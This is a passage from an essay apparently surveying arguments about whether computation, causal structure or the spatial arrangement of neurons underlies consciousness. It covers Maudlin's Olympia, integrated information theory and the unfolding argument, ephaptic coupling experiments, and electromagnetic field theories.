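According to the computationalist, tiny changes to unused parts would stop Olympia's toothache. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy without touching them. If a float pulled out a block, the gears would jam against the metal, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactual structure. Or suppose the chains rust a little on every run, until one day they would snap if pulled. Even though nothing pulls on them, on this view Olympia stops having toothaches that day.

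Maudlin applies the same reasoning to brains. In his example, perfect recordings of a person's neural activity on two occasions match in every detail, but somebody cut a synapse between the two occasions. That synapse played no part in the activity either time. A computationalist has to accept that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second.

Maudlin's argument doesn't rely on the intuition that clockwork is unlikely to have a mind. He sees no reason why water in pipes couldn't have a toothache if neurons can. He also considers a computer that performs one step every thousand years and lies in widely scattered pieces in between. He finds it odd that such a computer could be conscious but can't turn this into an objection. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for experience, though it might be necessary, and that the causes actually at work in a system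 matter too.

The weak point is supervenience, which is a stronger claim than physicalism. The metal between the gears is a physical fact about Olympia, so a physicalist can consistently say that it changes what she feels. But it is hard to believe that the metal could do this without touching anything. Campero and colleagues report a point of Klein's that supports Maudlin here: anaesthetics presumably work by blocking neurons that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed silent.

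Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a similar argument against Chalmers. Bishop imagines a robot running a program on a known input, and deletes one at a time the instructions that this run never reaches. The robot behaves exactly as before, but by the end it is little more than a recording. If it was conscious at first and no longer is, Chalmers's own objection about fading applies to his view. Fading seems even harder to accept here than in the patient with the chips, because the surgeons at least replaced parts that were in use.

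### Playing a brain's activity back to it

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) sets Zuboff's story in a laboratory. A volunteer sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every impulse in every neuron of her brain. They then play the recording back through voltage clamps, devices that hold a neuron at whatever voltage the experimenter chooses. All her neurons fire as before, including those that move her finger, so she presses the button again. But the clamps override the signals the neurons receive from one another. The question is whether she sees green during the replay.

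If she doesn't, then experience depends on something besides the firing of neurons. If she does, the researchers then use light to block the receptors at her synapses. This disconnects her neurons from one another, but their firing stays the same because the clamps already controlled it. Finally, while the playback continues, they cut her visual cortex free from the rest of her brain, leaving it in place at first and then taking it away.

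Someone might say that she still sees green after the cut but not after the removal. Gidon and colleagues note that this person thinks distance matters, and has to consider whether brain size affects consciousness. Someone who says that she sees green throughout has to accept that neurons scattered around the world could be conscious together. Gidon and colleagues think these results challenge the common assumption that the firing of neurons causes experience.

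They are much less of a problem for computational functionalism. Once the clamps take over, no neuron would respond to a change in another, so the original computation is no longer running. Maudlin gives the same answer to Zuboff.

A follow-up, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), describes a gentler kind of playback that does create a problem for computational functionalism. The researchers simulated a "brain" with five neurons and two inputs. Green light activates both inputs, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates at most one input, and only one neuron fires. They recorded the response to green and played it back through clamps that compare each neuron's voltage with the recording and inject current only where the two differ.

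When they showed the network a red light during playback, the clamps supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it a green light, the neurons matched the recording by themselves and the clamps injected nothing. In this case the neurons affected one another just as they would have without the clamps. But the network had lost its ability to respond to red or blue, because the clamps would have corrected any deviation from the recording.

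The researchers call such a device a "counterfactual eraser". If seeing green consists in performing the original computation, switching on the clamps changes or ends the experience without doing anything to the neurons. Green-tinted glasses would also make every light produce the response to green, but they wouldn't change the computation inside the brain. The researchers infer that the computation can change while brain activity stays the same, and that this challenges the view that experience arises from computation. They also suggest that the risk with AI is calling machines conscious when they aren't.

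Simulating five neurons can't tell us anything about experience directly, so the case depends on the argument, which is close to Maudlin's but uses equipment that laboratories already have. A living brain would also complicate the argument because neurons are noisy. No second response to green would match the first exactly, so the clamps would constantly make small corrections. The argument doesn't fully support the suggestion about AI, because even if computation isn't sufficient for consciousness, a machine could still have whatever else is needed, such as parts that physically drive one another.

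### What computationalists can answer

One answer is that the clamps are not part of the brain. A fragile vase in a padded box is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Similarly, the neurons are still disposed to respond to red, even though the clamps would stop them. The same goes for the metal between Olympia's gears. *Does neural computation feel like something?* replies that it doesn't matter whether we call the clamps internal or external, because the system can't reach some states while the clamps are on.

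So the answer depends on where the system ends. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that physics doesn't determine this boundary. He imagines a laptop that displays a maths question, and a robot that reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user. The algorithm differs depending on whether we count the robot as part of the system. As with relabelling voltages, an observer's choice shouldn't affect whether anyone is in pain. Percy thinks some complex algorithms might avoid this difficulty, though he finds no existing theory that does. Even with a principled boundary, the answer about padded boxes wouldn't cover the cut synapse or the rusted chains, because there the disposition itself has gone.

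Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, instead restrict the computations that could matter by proposing two conditions. First, the relevant property must not depend on how anyone labels the system's states, just as the angles of a triangle don't change when we swap the x-axis and the y-axis. Second, the system's parts must constrain one another in a way that intervening on them would reveal. Their example is a Hopfield network, a simple network that stores patterns. If we disturb one of its units slightly, the network corrects the error, while some larger disturbances make it settle into a different pattern. Neither a lookup table with the same outputs nor a recording is organized this way. Ma and Kanai don't conclude that Hopfield networks are conscious, because they consider the conditions necessary but not sufficient.

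Ma and Kanai also reply to the charge of arbitrariness. They agree that labels are up to the observer, but argue that boundaries and variables are not up to the observer in the same way. A poor choice of variables leads to predictions that experiments fail to confirm, whereas a label can't be wrong. Once scientists have chosen the boundaries and variables, the system's behaviour under intervention determines the grain. This is a good reply to Putnam but a less convincing one to Percy, because predictions about the laptop alone and about the laptop with the robot can both be correct. Ma and Kanai accept that they have no principle within the system itself for choosing the boundary.

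Ma and Kanai's conditions probably exclude Olympia. We could change the state of Klara's gears without moving her to another trough, and her computation would continue from the new state. While Olympia's arm is running, its position is both her internal state and her place on the tape, so we can't change one without the other. A computationalist can therefore deny that she shares Klara's organization. But Ma and Kanai also say that external clamping can destroy the required structure. This seems to commit them to saying that clamps could affect consciousness even if they never inject any current.

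Someone who can't accept this could say that only the causal connections in use matter. On this view, the volunteer in the 2022 experiment stops seeing green when the clamps override her neurons, but the inactive clamps of 2025 don't affect experience. These seem the most natural conclusions. But it is hard to define a causal connection without again relying on what might have happened. Philosophers often say that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. With the inactive clamps in place, a neuron would have fired even if its neighbour hadn't, because the clamp would have made it fire. So on this definition the neighbour no longer causes it to fire. The 2025 argument therefore relies on a mechanistic idea of causation, in which it matters how one event actually produced another.

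### Integrated information theory and Φ

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a system has upon itself. Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure there is.

To find Φ, we take a set of units in their present state and measure how much that state narrows down what the units did a moment ago and what they will do next. We then cut the set in two, replace the signals across the cut with noise, and measure how much of that constraint is lost. After trying every cut, we keep the one that loses the least. If some cut loses nothing, the set is not a single whole and its Φ is zero. Where sets overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. Nobody can do this for a brain because there are too many cuts to try. Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*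 can be divided into two groups in more than 10⁹⁰ ways.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept what Maudlin considered absurd, that inactive parts can affect consciousness. Since Φ depends on what units could do, a brain whose neurons were all silent but able to fire could still have a high Φ, and clamps that never inject current can lower Φ drastically. According to *Does neural computation feel like something?*, this is as counterintuitive as the corresponding result for computational functionalism, but it doesn't formally contradict the theory, which is about what a system is rather than what it does.

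High Φ doesn't require intelligence either. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, whether or not it did anything useful. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

### Unfolding a feedback circuit

Consider a circuit with two on-off units, A and B. At each step, A turns on if exactly one of two things is on: the current input, or B at the previous step. B copies what A was at the previous step, and B is also the output. Both units start off. If the input is on, off, on, off, this happens:

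| Step | Input | A | B (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the feedback from B to A, A would have copied the input and been on at step 3, so B would have been on at step 4. Because A and B affect each other, any cut between them removes an effect of one on the other, and Φ is above zero.

We can now build a circuit that behaves the same way without feedback. We make a fresh copy of each unit for each step, A₁ to A₄ and B₁ to B₄. A₃ receives the third input and a signal from B₂, B₄ receives a signal from A₃, and so on. Each copy of B sends its state to a shared output. For every possible input, this circuit of eight units gives the same four outputs as the original. But signals only travel forwards, so no unit affects a unit that affects it. The earliest units receive no signals back from later ones, so blocking signals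 in that direction changes nothing, and the Φ of the whole circuit is zero.

The equivalence holds for only four steps, and each further step needs two more units. Unfolding one minute of a brain's activity in one-millisecond steps would take 60,000 copies of every neuron, which is impractical but possible in principle.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, use this possibility against integrated information theory and every other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure:

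1. Scientists learn whether people are conscious from reports and other behaviour.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a feedforward system that responds to every input in the same way.
3. So no experiment on behaviour can tell the two apart. Scientists can't use the difference in wiring to decide which is conscious, since the role of wiring is what they are trying to find out.
4. If the feedforward system is conscious, the theory is false. If the theory's supporters insist that it is not conscious, no experiment could show that they are right.

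Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) reply that this argument is behaviourist because it treats inputs and outputs as the only admissible evidence. Supporters of the theory start from what we each know about our own experience. They test the theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then extend it to systems whose reports we can't rely on. Other sciences also draw conclusions about things nobody can observe, such as the inside of a black hole.

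This reply answers the charge that the theory is untestable. But a functionalist theory could fit the same human data and imply that the unfolded system is conscious. The evidence from people would then give no reason to prefer a theory based on causal structure. The argument also applies to many computational functionalists, because they care about the algorithm and not just about inputs and outputs. If they think that experience requires feedback, they face the same question about the unfolded system.

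In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to ordinary computers by comparing a small network of on-off units with a simple stored-program computer that simulates it. The computer reproduces everything the network does, but its units don't form a whole with the network's causal structure. This result doesn't depend on which function the computer simulates. They conclude that a computer could simulate a human brain, perhaps down to its neurons, without having that brain's experience. This conclusion follows from the theory's definitions, so it is not further evidence for the theory. It also doesn't rule out consciousness in all machines, because hardware whose parts were physically connected like the network would have the network's causal structure.

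### Testing the theory in people

Researchers can't measure Φ in a brain, so they test predictions derived from the theory and further assumptions. In an early test, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) sent a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measured how complex the electrical response was. Responses were more complex in people who were awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This fits the theory, but many rival theories also predict that a conscious brain will respond in a complex way.

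*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports a more demanding test. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. Global workspace theorists think that broadcasting makes information conscious, and they give the prefrontal cortex an important part in broadcasting. Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for particular targets.

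| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what people see? | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both, but orientation not found in prefrontal cortex |
| How long does activity last? | As long as the image is visible | Bursts when the image appears and disappears | Lasting activity at the back, and mostly no burst when the image disappeared |
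| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

Integrated information theory did fairly well on the first two questions but failed on synchrony. The failure is the most relevant result here because the synchrony prediction was the closest to the theory's claim that connections between neurons determine experience. However, the patients' electrodes covered only parts of the brain, so they may have missed some synchrony. The two successes are also weak evidence that causal structure matters. A functionalist could also think that the relevant processing happens at the back of the cortex, and the study did not compare a normal brain with an unfolded one, which would have the same function but a different causal structure.

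### Is causal structure idle?

Suppose engineers unfold one minute of Maria's brain activity into a vast feedforward network that receives the same signals from her burnt tongue and produces the same words, "that hurt". According to integrated information theory, Maria is in pain and the network feels nothing. This case seems to resemble that of the carbon-13 twin, whose missing property made no difference to its behavior.

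But Maria would behave very differently if surgeons cut the feedback in her brain without replacing it, just as B would have been on at step 4 without the signal to A. The network produces the same words only because thousands of copies of each neuron replace that feedback. It is therefore like the twin whose chips replace a working property, and Maria's feedback can still be among the reasons she says that it hurt.

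Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that even unused causal structure matters to consciousness, so it matters whether a silent neuron is merely inactive or has been made unable to fire. Suppose that while Maria holds her cup, researchers disable a large group of neurons that would have stayed silent for the next second. No other neuron fires differently, so she says the same words for the same reasons. If her experience changed, nothing she said during that second could reveal it, and her reports would again be right only by luck.

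A defender can answer that the silent neurons work at other times, so evolution could have favoured brains that have them. That explains why Maria has the neurons, but not how they could affect what she says while they are silent. Someone who wants causal structure to pass this test could count only the connections active at the time, but would then have to replace Φ, which also counts inactive ones.

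## Tissue and animal experiments on the position of neurons

In the thought experiments, surgeons deliver every signal on time and imitate every electric field, so moving a neuron changes only its place. Nobody does this for real neurons, so one that kept all its connections but sat somewhere else might fire differently. Spatial arrangement would then affect what the brain does, and the argument against idle properties wouldn't count against it.

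### Köhler's cortical currents

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, thought that perception depended on where activity occurs in the cortex as well as on which neurons are connected. He held that when someone looks at an elephant, part of the cortex becomes a single unit whose organization matches the elephant the person sees. Lindahl and Århem (2016), in *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields*, describe how he developed this into a field theory of perception. In this theory, the brain processes behind perception take place in a continuous medium, and events in one part influence events elsewhere in a way that depends on how the two are related. According to Stadler (1981), in *Feldtheorie heute*, Köhler saw the network of neurons as merely the energy supply for processes that spread freely through the tissue.

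Köhler's evidence came from perception. For example, the apparent distance between two touches on the skin can depend on whether they occur at the same time or one after the other. He also studied figural after-effects with Hans Wallach. In one experiment, a person stares at a cross while a figure is visible nearby. Two test figures then replace the figure. One looks smaller, paler and farther away than the other, although they would normally look alike.

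Köhler and Wallach gave an electrical explanation. The first figure makes a patch of visual cortex drive a current through the surrounding tissue, and this current gradually raises the tissue's resistance. When a test figure activates the same area, the higher resistance disturbs the new current, so the person sees the test figure distorted.

Köhler and his colleagues looked for these currents. They moved a strip of light across people's field of view and recorded a slow positive voltage shift at the back of the head, which peaked as the light crossed the point where the person was looking. They found a similar response on the exposed cortex of cats. These recordings show that slow currents accompany seeing, but the currents could be a by-product of neurons that interact only through synapses. In the horseshoe crab's eye, the physiologist Haldan Hartline found that active cells inhibit their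 neighbours through side branches. Ordinary wiring can therefore let nearby cells influence one another much as they would in a field. Stadler denied that this mechanism could explain figural after-effects, but it gave physiologists a good explanation of other contrast effects.

### Metal, mica and knife cuts

Köhler's theory predicts that redirecting electric currents in the brain should change what an animal sees. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this by placing strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts electricity far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) reports that the metal did not disrupt the monkeys' vision. Lashley's group concluded that the currents Köhler proposed were "not an important factor in cerebral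 integration".

Roger Sperry, a neurobiologist at Caltech, described similar experiments on cats in 1957. His group filled the visual cortex with tantalum wires to short-circuit its electric currents and left the wires in place for months. The cats could still tell apart difficult patterns they had learned before the operation, and the wires had no measurable effect on any visual reaction. In other cats, the researchers inserted upright plates of mica, an insulator, to block the currents. These cats did somewhat worse, but control operations linked the impairment to tissue damage rather than to the insulation.

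The group also sliced the visual cortex in a criss-cross pattern. In two cats the cuts had negligible effects. In a third, the researchers made the cuts as numerous and close together as they could. Four weeks later, that cat performed only one or two levels below its earlier standard. Several months after the operation, it could distinguish a triangle from a range of other figures, and it readily learned a new size-comparison task.

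Sperry had already tried this on monkeys. In *Horizontal Intracortical Organization in the Cerebral Control of Limb Movement* (1945), he reported cutting the arm area of the cortex into squares about 2.4 mm across. The cuts severed sideways connections within the cortex but spared fibres that loop down through the white matter beneath it. On the first day, the monkeys showed only a little weakness in their finger movements and some preference for the other hand. By the seventh day, observers who hadn't been told which arm was affected could not identify it. Removing the whole area in other monkeys severely paralysed the arm for a month or longer.

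These results are strong evidence against Köhler's theory, because wires and plates throughout the visual cortex should have distorted any broad pattern of current. They are not quite conclusive, because metal in salty fluid builds up charge at its surface. This charge opposes a steady current, so the inserts may have short-circuited less current than the researchers intended. Köhler disputed the experiments in a 1965 paper, and in 1981 Stadler still called Lashley's and Sperry's work extremely controversial.

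Bruce MacIver published another rebuttal in 2022. As Hunt and MacIver present it, the relevant fields are near fields that fill the tissue at every depth, not waves that travel away from a source, so metal on the surface couldn't remove them. This is a reasonable objection to the gold foil but a weaker one to the wires and mica plates, which went into the cortex.

The knife cuts are evidence against activity that spreads through the cortex from cell to cell over several millimetres, but they are much weaker evidence against fields. In the monkeys, each cut was only about 0.08 mm wide and filled with clotted blood, which conducts electricity. Later experiments found electrical effects that crossed wider gaps. Neighbouring neurons inside each square also remained as close together as before, so the cuts are hardly evidence against fields that act between cells a tenth of a millimetre apart.

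Lashley did not favour wiring as an alternative. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* recounts his speculation that the cortex could be sliced off, turned through 180 degrees and left to reconnect at random without much effect on behaviour. Sperry believed in specific connections, and experiments on frogs supported him. His colleague Nancy Miner cut a flap of skin from a tadpole's trunk and replaced it the other way round, so that some of the belly skin ended up on the back. When she tickled the adult frog there, it scratched its belly. The nerves had formed the connections appropriate to belly skin, and the frog's response depended on those connections.

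### How one neuron's field reaches another

Ephaptic coupling is a more local effect than the one Köhler proposed. It works as follows.

1. When a neuron fires or receives a signal at a synapse, ions cross its membrane and carry an electric current.
2. The current has to complete a loop. It runs along the inside of the cell, leaves through another part of the membrane and returns through the fluid outside.
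3. The fluid resists the current, so the voltage in the fluid varies from place to place. This variation is an electric field.
4. A neighbouring neuron lies in the same fluid. Its membrane voltage is the difference between the voltages inside and outside, so the field changes it. Typically, one end of the cell becomes slightly easier to excite and the other end slightly harder.

Angélique Arvanitaki coined the term for this kind of interaction in 1942, after showing that activity in one squid axon could evoke a response in another axon touching it. A well-known example in an intact circuit involves the goldfish's Mauthner cell, a large neuron that helps the fish escape. *Neuron matters* reports that a single impulse in this cell makes 40 to 80 nearby neurons fire almost at once, and describes studies of the cell as the first clear evidence of such interactions.

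Neuroscientists have usually assumed that electric fields have a negligible effect on neurons in most of the brain. Shifman and Lewis (2018), in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics*, explain that the fluid around neurons conducts fairly well, so little voltage builds up in it. Another reason for doubt is that a field acts on whatever is nearby, whereas a synapse acts on a particular cell. Shifman and Lewis (2017), in *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects*, call the field's effect "nonspecific and diffuse".

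The brain's electric fields also look too weak to make a resting neuron fire. According to *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays*, voltages in the fluid of the cortex are generally around 100 microvolts. A resting neuron's membrane voltage has to change by at least 20 millivolts, 200 times as much, before it fires. Lindahl and Århem calculate that this would take a field of at least 50 volts per metre even under the most favourable conditions, many times stronger than the field around an active neuron. But many neurons in a working brain are already close to firing, and a weaker field could still affect whether and when they fire.

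### Measurements in slices of brain

Researchers can keep a thin slice of brain alive in a dish and record from it while they apply an electric field. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick (2010) did this with the visual cortex of ferrets. The slices produced slow waves on their own, as neurons alternated between active and silent periods. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre shortened the silent periods, so the waves came more often. Alternating fields synchronized the waves with the field, especially if its frequency was close to the waves' natural frequency.

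These fields are about 12 to 100 times weaker than the 50 volts per metre needed to make a resting neuron fire. They can still have an effect, and a computer model suggests this is because the field nudges many connected neurons at once and their synapses amplify the result.

An applied field might behave differently from one the brain produces. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* describes how Fröhlich and McCormick addressed this by recording fields in living animals and applying the same waveforms to the slices, which made the slow rhythm markedly stronger. They also modified the slice's own field with a real-time feedback system, and the results supported the idea that the field affects the activity that produces it.

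Costas Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) measured the effect of electric fields on individual cells in slices of rodent cortex, recording from up to 12 large pyramidal neurons at a time. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* reports that the fields changed the neurons' voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. This was still enough to influence when they fired, particularly if the field fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. *The Spectro-Contextual Encoding and Retrieval Theory of Episodic Memory* adds that the fields could coordinate the firing of groups of neurons without any synaptic activity. But these researchers, too, used electrodes to produce the fields.

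Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues (2019) provided more direct evidence that position matters. They studied waves that occur less than once a second in slices of mouse hippocampus, and cut a slice completely in two. No synapse could carry a signal across the cut, but the waves crossed it with almost no change in the measured voltage. Reviewers were so surprised that they asked the team to replicate the result twice before publication. The cells' own activity supplied the electric field. Its effect mostly disappeared when the pieces were about 0.4 mm apart, according to Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, an opinion piece by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt.

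*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* extends the finding to faster rhythms. In six hippocampal slices, a laser triggered waves of 5 to 50 cycles per second, which also crossed a complete cut. They travelled at only about 10 cm per second.

That is hard to reconcile with the most ambitious claim in Hunt's article, that fields have a potential information density up to 125 billion times higher than neural firing. Hunt reports that fields spread about 5,000 times faster than neural firing, and cubes this number to allow for the brain's three dimensions. But a faster signal does not necessarily carry more information. A field that acts on every nearby cell at once may carry rather little, because it can't affect neighbouring cells separately, as synapses can.

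### Influence and reliance

Weak electric fields can affect when neurons fire even in a living brain, where there is far more background activity to drown them out than in a slice. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* (2021) reports an experiment on three ferrets in which fields below 0.5 volts per metre made neurons fire in time with the stimulation. But the researchers applied these fields from outside, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain's own fields do the same.

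Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller (2023) studied the brain's own fields during memory tasks. Hunt and MacIver say this work demonstrated a causal role for ephaptic coupling in forming memory networks. This seems too strong, because detecting a field's influence during a task doesn't show whether the animal could have done the task without it. Hunt and MacIver both favour field theories of consciousness, but they mention no newer experiment in living animals in their April 2026 history.

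The brain may not rely on every influence we can measure. When a pianist strikes a key with the pedal down, other strings vibrate faintly too. This vibration is measurable and slightly changes the sound, but the tune would be the same without it. Similarly, neurons might disturb one another through their fields while the brain needs only synapses to function.

To test whether the brain relies on ephaptic coupling, researchers would have to cancel the fields while the synapses kept working, and see whether the animal lost an ability. This is difficult because the currents that accompany synaptic activity also produce the fields. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021) says that separating the two is still an experimental challenge. Working with brain slices, the researchers instead drove one network at a chosen rhythm and found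 that its field affected the activity and rhythm of the network beside it. This is good evidence that natural fields influence neighbouring tissue, but an experiment on slices can't show whether an animal would lose an ability without those fields.

Lashley's and Sperry's experiments still come closest to testing whether animals rely on these fields, and they found no clear loss. But they measured only a few visual skills, and the metal and mica may have left many small-scale fields intact. A 2024 computational study cited by Hunt and MacIver found that ephaptic coupling raised the complexity of a simulated network by 7% to 13%, but a more complex network does not necessarily see or remember better. So there is now strong evidence that fields influence neurons, but much weaker evidence that animals need this influence for anything they do.

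### Delays and diffusion

Position also affects the brain in less controversial ways. For example, distance delays a signal, and the delay can change whether the next cell fires, as in the thought experiments with scattered neurons.

Fields can alter these delays. In early experiments, impulses that started at slightly different times on parallel axons synchronized and slowed each other down if the surrounding fluid had high resistance. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* models the same interaction in the bundles that connect different parts of the brain. In the model, a signal's travel time depends partly on activity in neighbouring fibres, so a wiring diagram with one fixed delay per fibre would leave out this effect.

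Chemicals can reach cells without a synapse too. Active neurons release potassium ions into the surrounding fluid, for instance, and a build-up of potassium makes nearby neurons easier to excite. Diffusion is quick over very short distances and slow over longer ones, because the time it takes increases with the square of the distance:

t ≈ x² / 6D,

where x is the distance and D measures how fast the substance spreads. Suppose that D is 300 square micrometres per second. The substance then takes about 0.06 seconds to spread 10 micrometres, but about 5.6 seconds to spread 100. A cell next to an active neuron might therefore respond almost at once, while one a tenth of a millimetre away would respond several seconds later, if the substance still had any effect when it arrived.

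### One neuron's voltage

We can put the wiring, the delays and the field into one simplified equation. Let Vᵢ be the membrane voltage of neuron i. Then

C · dVᵢ/dt = −g(Vᵢ − V₀) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ) + g k Eᵢ.

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and g is how easily current leaks through it. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, V₀. The second adds up the synaptic inputs, where sⱼ is the signal from neuron j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection, and dᵢⱼ is the delay. In the last term, Eᵢ is the strength of the field along neuron i, and k is the voltage change the field produces per unit of strength.

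The field depends on where the neurons are:

Eᵢ = Σₘ F(xᵢ − xₘ) · Iₘ(t).

Here xᵢ and xₘ are the positions of neurons i and m, and Iₘ is the current of neuron m. F describes how the effect changes with distance and direction. The sum includes every neuron m other than i, whether or not it is connected to i. Moving a neuron changes F even if every w and d stays the same.

If the inputs stay constant for long enough, the voltage settles at

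Vᵢ = V₀ + (synaptic input)/g + kEᵢ.

Suppose the neuron rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −50. Lindahl and Århem estimate that a field of 50 volts per metre changes the voltage by at most 20 millivolts, so k is at most 0.4 millivolts for each volt per metre. Suppose also that a small group of active cells nearby produces a field of 0.5 volts per metre. Because the current that leaves these cells also returns to them, their field falls off roughly with the cube of distance, so moving the group twice as far away reduces the field to about an eighth.

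| Situation | Synaptic input adds | Field | Voltage | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting neuron, group nearby | 0 mV | 0.5 V/m | −69.8 mV | no |
| Neuron near threshold, group nearby | 19.9 mV | 0.5 V/m | −49.9 mV | yes |
| Neuron near threshold, group twice as far away | 19.9 mV | 0.06 V/m | −50.08 mV | no |
| Neuron near threshold and turned upside down, group nearby | 19.9 mV | −0.5 V/m | −50.3 mV | no |

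Moving the group or turning the neuron over changes whether it fires, even though the synaptic input is the same. But the field affects firing only when that input is within a narrow range. If the synapses had added 19 millivolts or 21, neither change would have affected whether the neuron fired.

In a real brain, a neuron's current also affects the cells that are affecting it. Shifman and Lewis point out that modellers usually simulate the neurons first and calculate the field afterwards, so the field can't change what the simulated neurons do. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026) avoids this by solving for the inside of the cell, its membrane and the surrounding fluid together.

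### Positions stored as numbers

A computer that solves these equations has to use each neuron's position, xᵢ, which it stores as three numbers. Similarly, an airline's booking system may record that Lima is about 9,500 km from Madrid, although the two entries sit side by side on the same disk. If a simulated neuron moves to twice the distance from its neighbour, the computer changes a number and calculates a weaker field, but no part of the computer has to move.

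The computer can run the simulation without the neurons' coordinates. For a thousand neurons, we could calculate how strongly each one's current affects every other and store the results as 999,000 coupling strengths. We could then delete the 3,000 coordinates, and the simulation would produce the same voltages. The list of couplings is much less convenient, but it contains everything about position that affects the firing.

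A computational functionalist can therefore accept every result from the slices and count the field as part of the computation, as with heat flow in McLean's example. The simulation needs more computing power as more physical detail turns out to matter, but that is not a reason to think it lacks experience.

Someone who thinks consciousness requires neurons to be physically arranged in a certain way can also accept every result. The experiments show that spatial arrangement has effects, at least in slices, which removes one objection to the view. But the view also claims that a system without the arrangement would lack experience, even if it calculated all those effects correctly.

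If researchers cancelled the fields in a monkey's visual cortex and the monkey could no longer recognise shapes, they would have shown that the brain relies on where its neurons are. But if a computer could restore the monkey's performance by sending each neuron a correction to replace the missing field, the dispute about Maria's chips would arise again. To argue that the monkey's experience was still missing, a defender of spatial arrangement would need a reason to think that experience depends on the field or the arrangement itself. Some theories claim that it depends on the field, because they identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field.

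## Electromagnetic field theories and their tests in people

Electromagnetic field theorists offer a reason why the position of neurons would matter to consciousness. They think that experience belongs to the field that neurons produce together, and moving the neurons changes that field. According to *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (Hunt, Schooler and colleagues, 2024), the idea is more than 70 years old, but wide interest in it is new.

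The strength of the brain's electromagnetic field depends heavily on how its neurons are arranged. The large pyramidal cells of the cortex lie side by side and point the same way. As a rough calculation, if 10,000 of them are active at once and each adds 1 unit to the field at a nearby point, together they produce 10,000 units. If they pointed in random directions, most of their contributions would cancel, typically leaving about √10,000, or 100 units. The same would happen if they pointed the same way but fired at random times. Scrambling a brain's neurons could therefore remove most of its field without changing how they are connected.

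Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, uses a similar case against functionalism, in which the brain's neurons are joined by optical fibres and spread through the whole Earth, about 2.2 km apart, with their positions scrambled. For a functionalist, nothing important changes as long as the signals arrive on time. Poom doubts that such a network could have a unified experience. Cassander has the same doubt in Zuboff's story but can only refer vaguely to an "experiential field", whereas a field theorist can name something physical that the scattered neurons no longer produce.

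Hunt and colleagues also claim more broadly that most physicalist theories of consciousness are really field theories, because gravity and the nuclear forces probably play no part in consciousness. This makes the view too easy to accept, since transistors and electrical appliances are electromagnetic too. The distinctive claim of field theories is that experience depends on the shape of the field in and around the neurons, over and above the signals they exchange.

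### The binding and boundary problems

When Maria watches a red ball roll past, different parts of her visual cortex respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet she sees one red, round, moving ball. The *binding problem* is the question of how these separate signals form one experience.

McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, argues that neurons can't solve this problem by themselves. He thinks they combine information like an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs, but it comes slightly later, when the inputs may already have changed, and a single bit can't record the values of both. He compares neurons to the offices of a university, which jointly decide whom to admit although the information never comes together in any one physical thing. He argues that information does come together in a field, because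 the field at each point reflects all the charges around it at once. His example in *Carving Nature at Its Joints* is a compass needle, whose direction reflects the magnetism of the whole planet.

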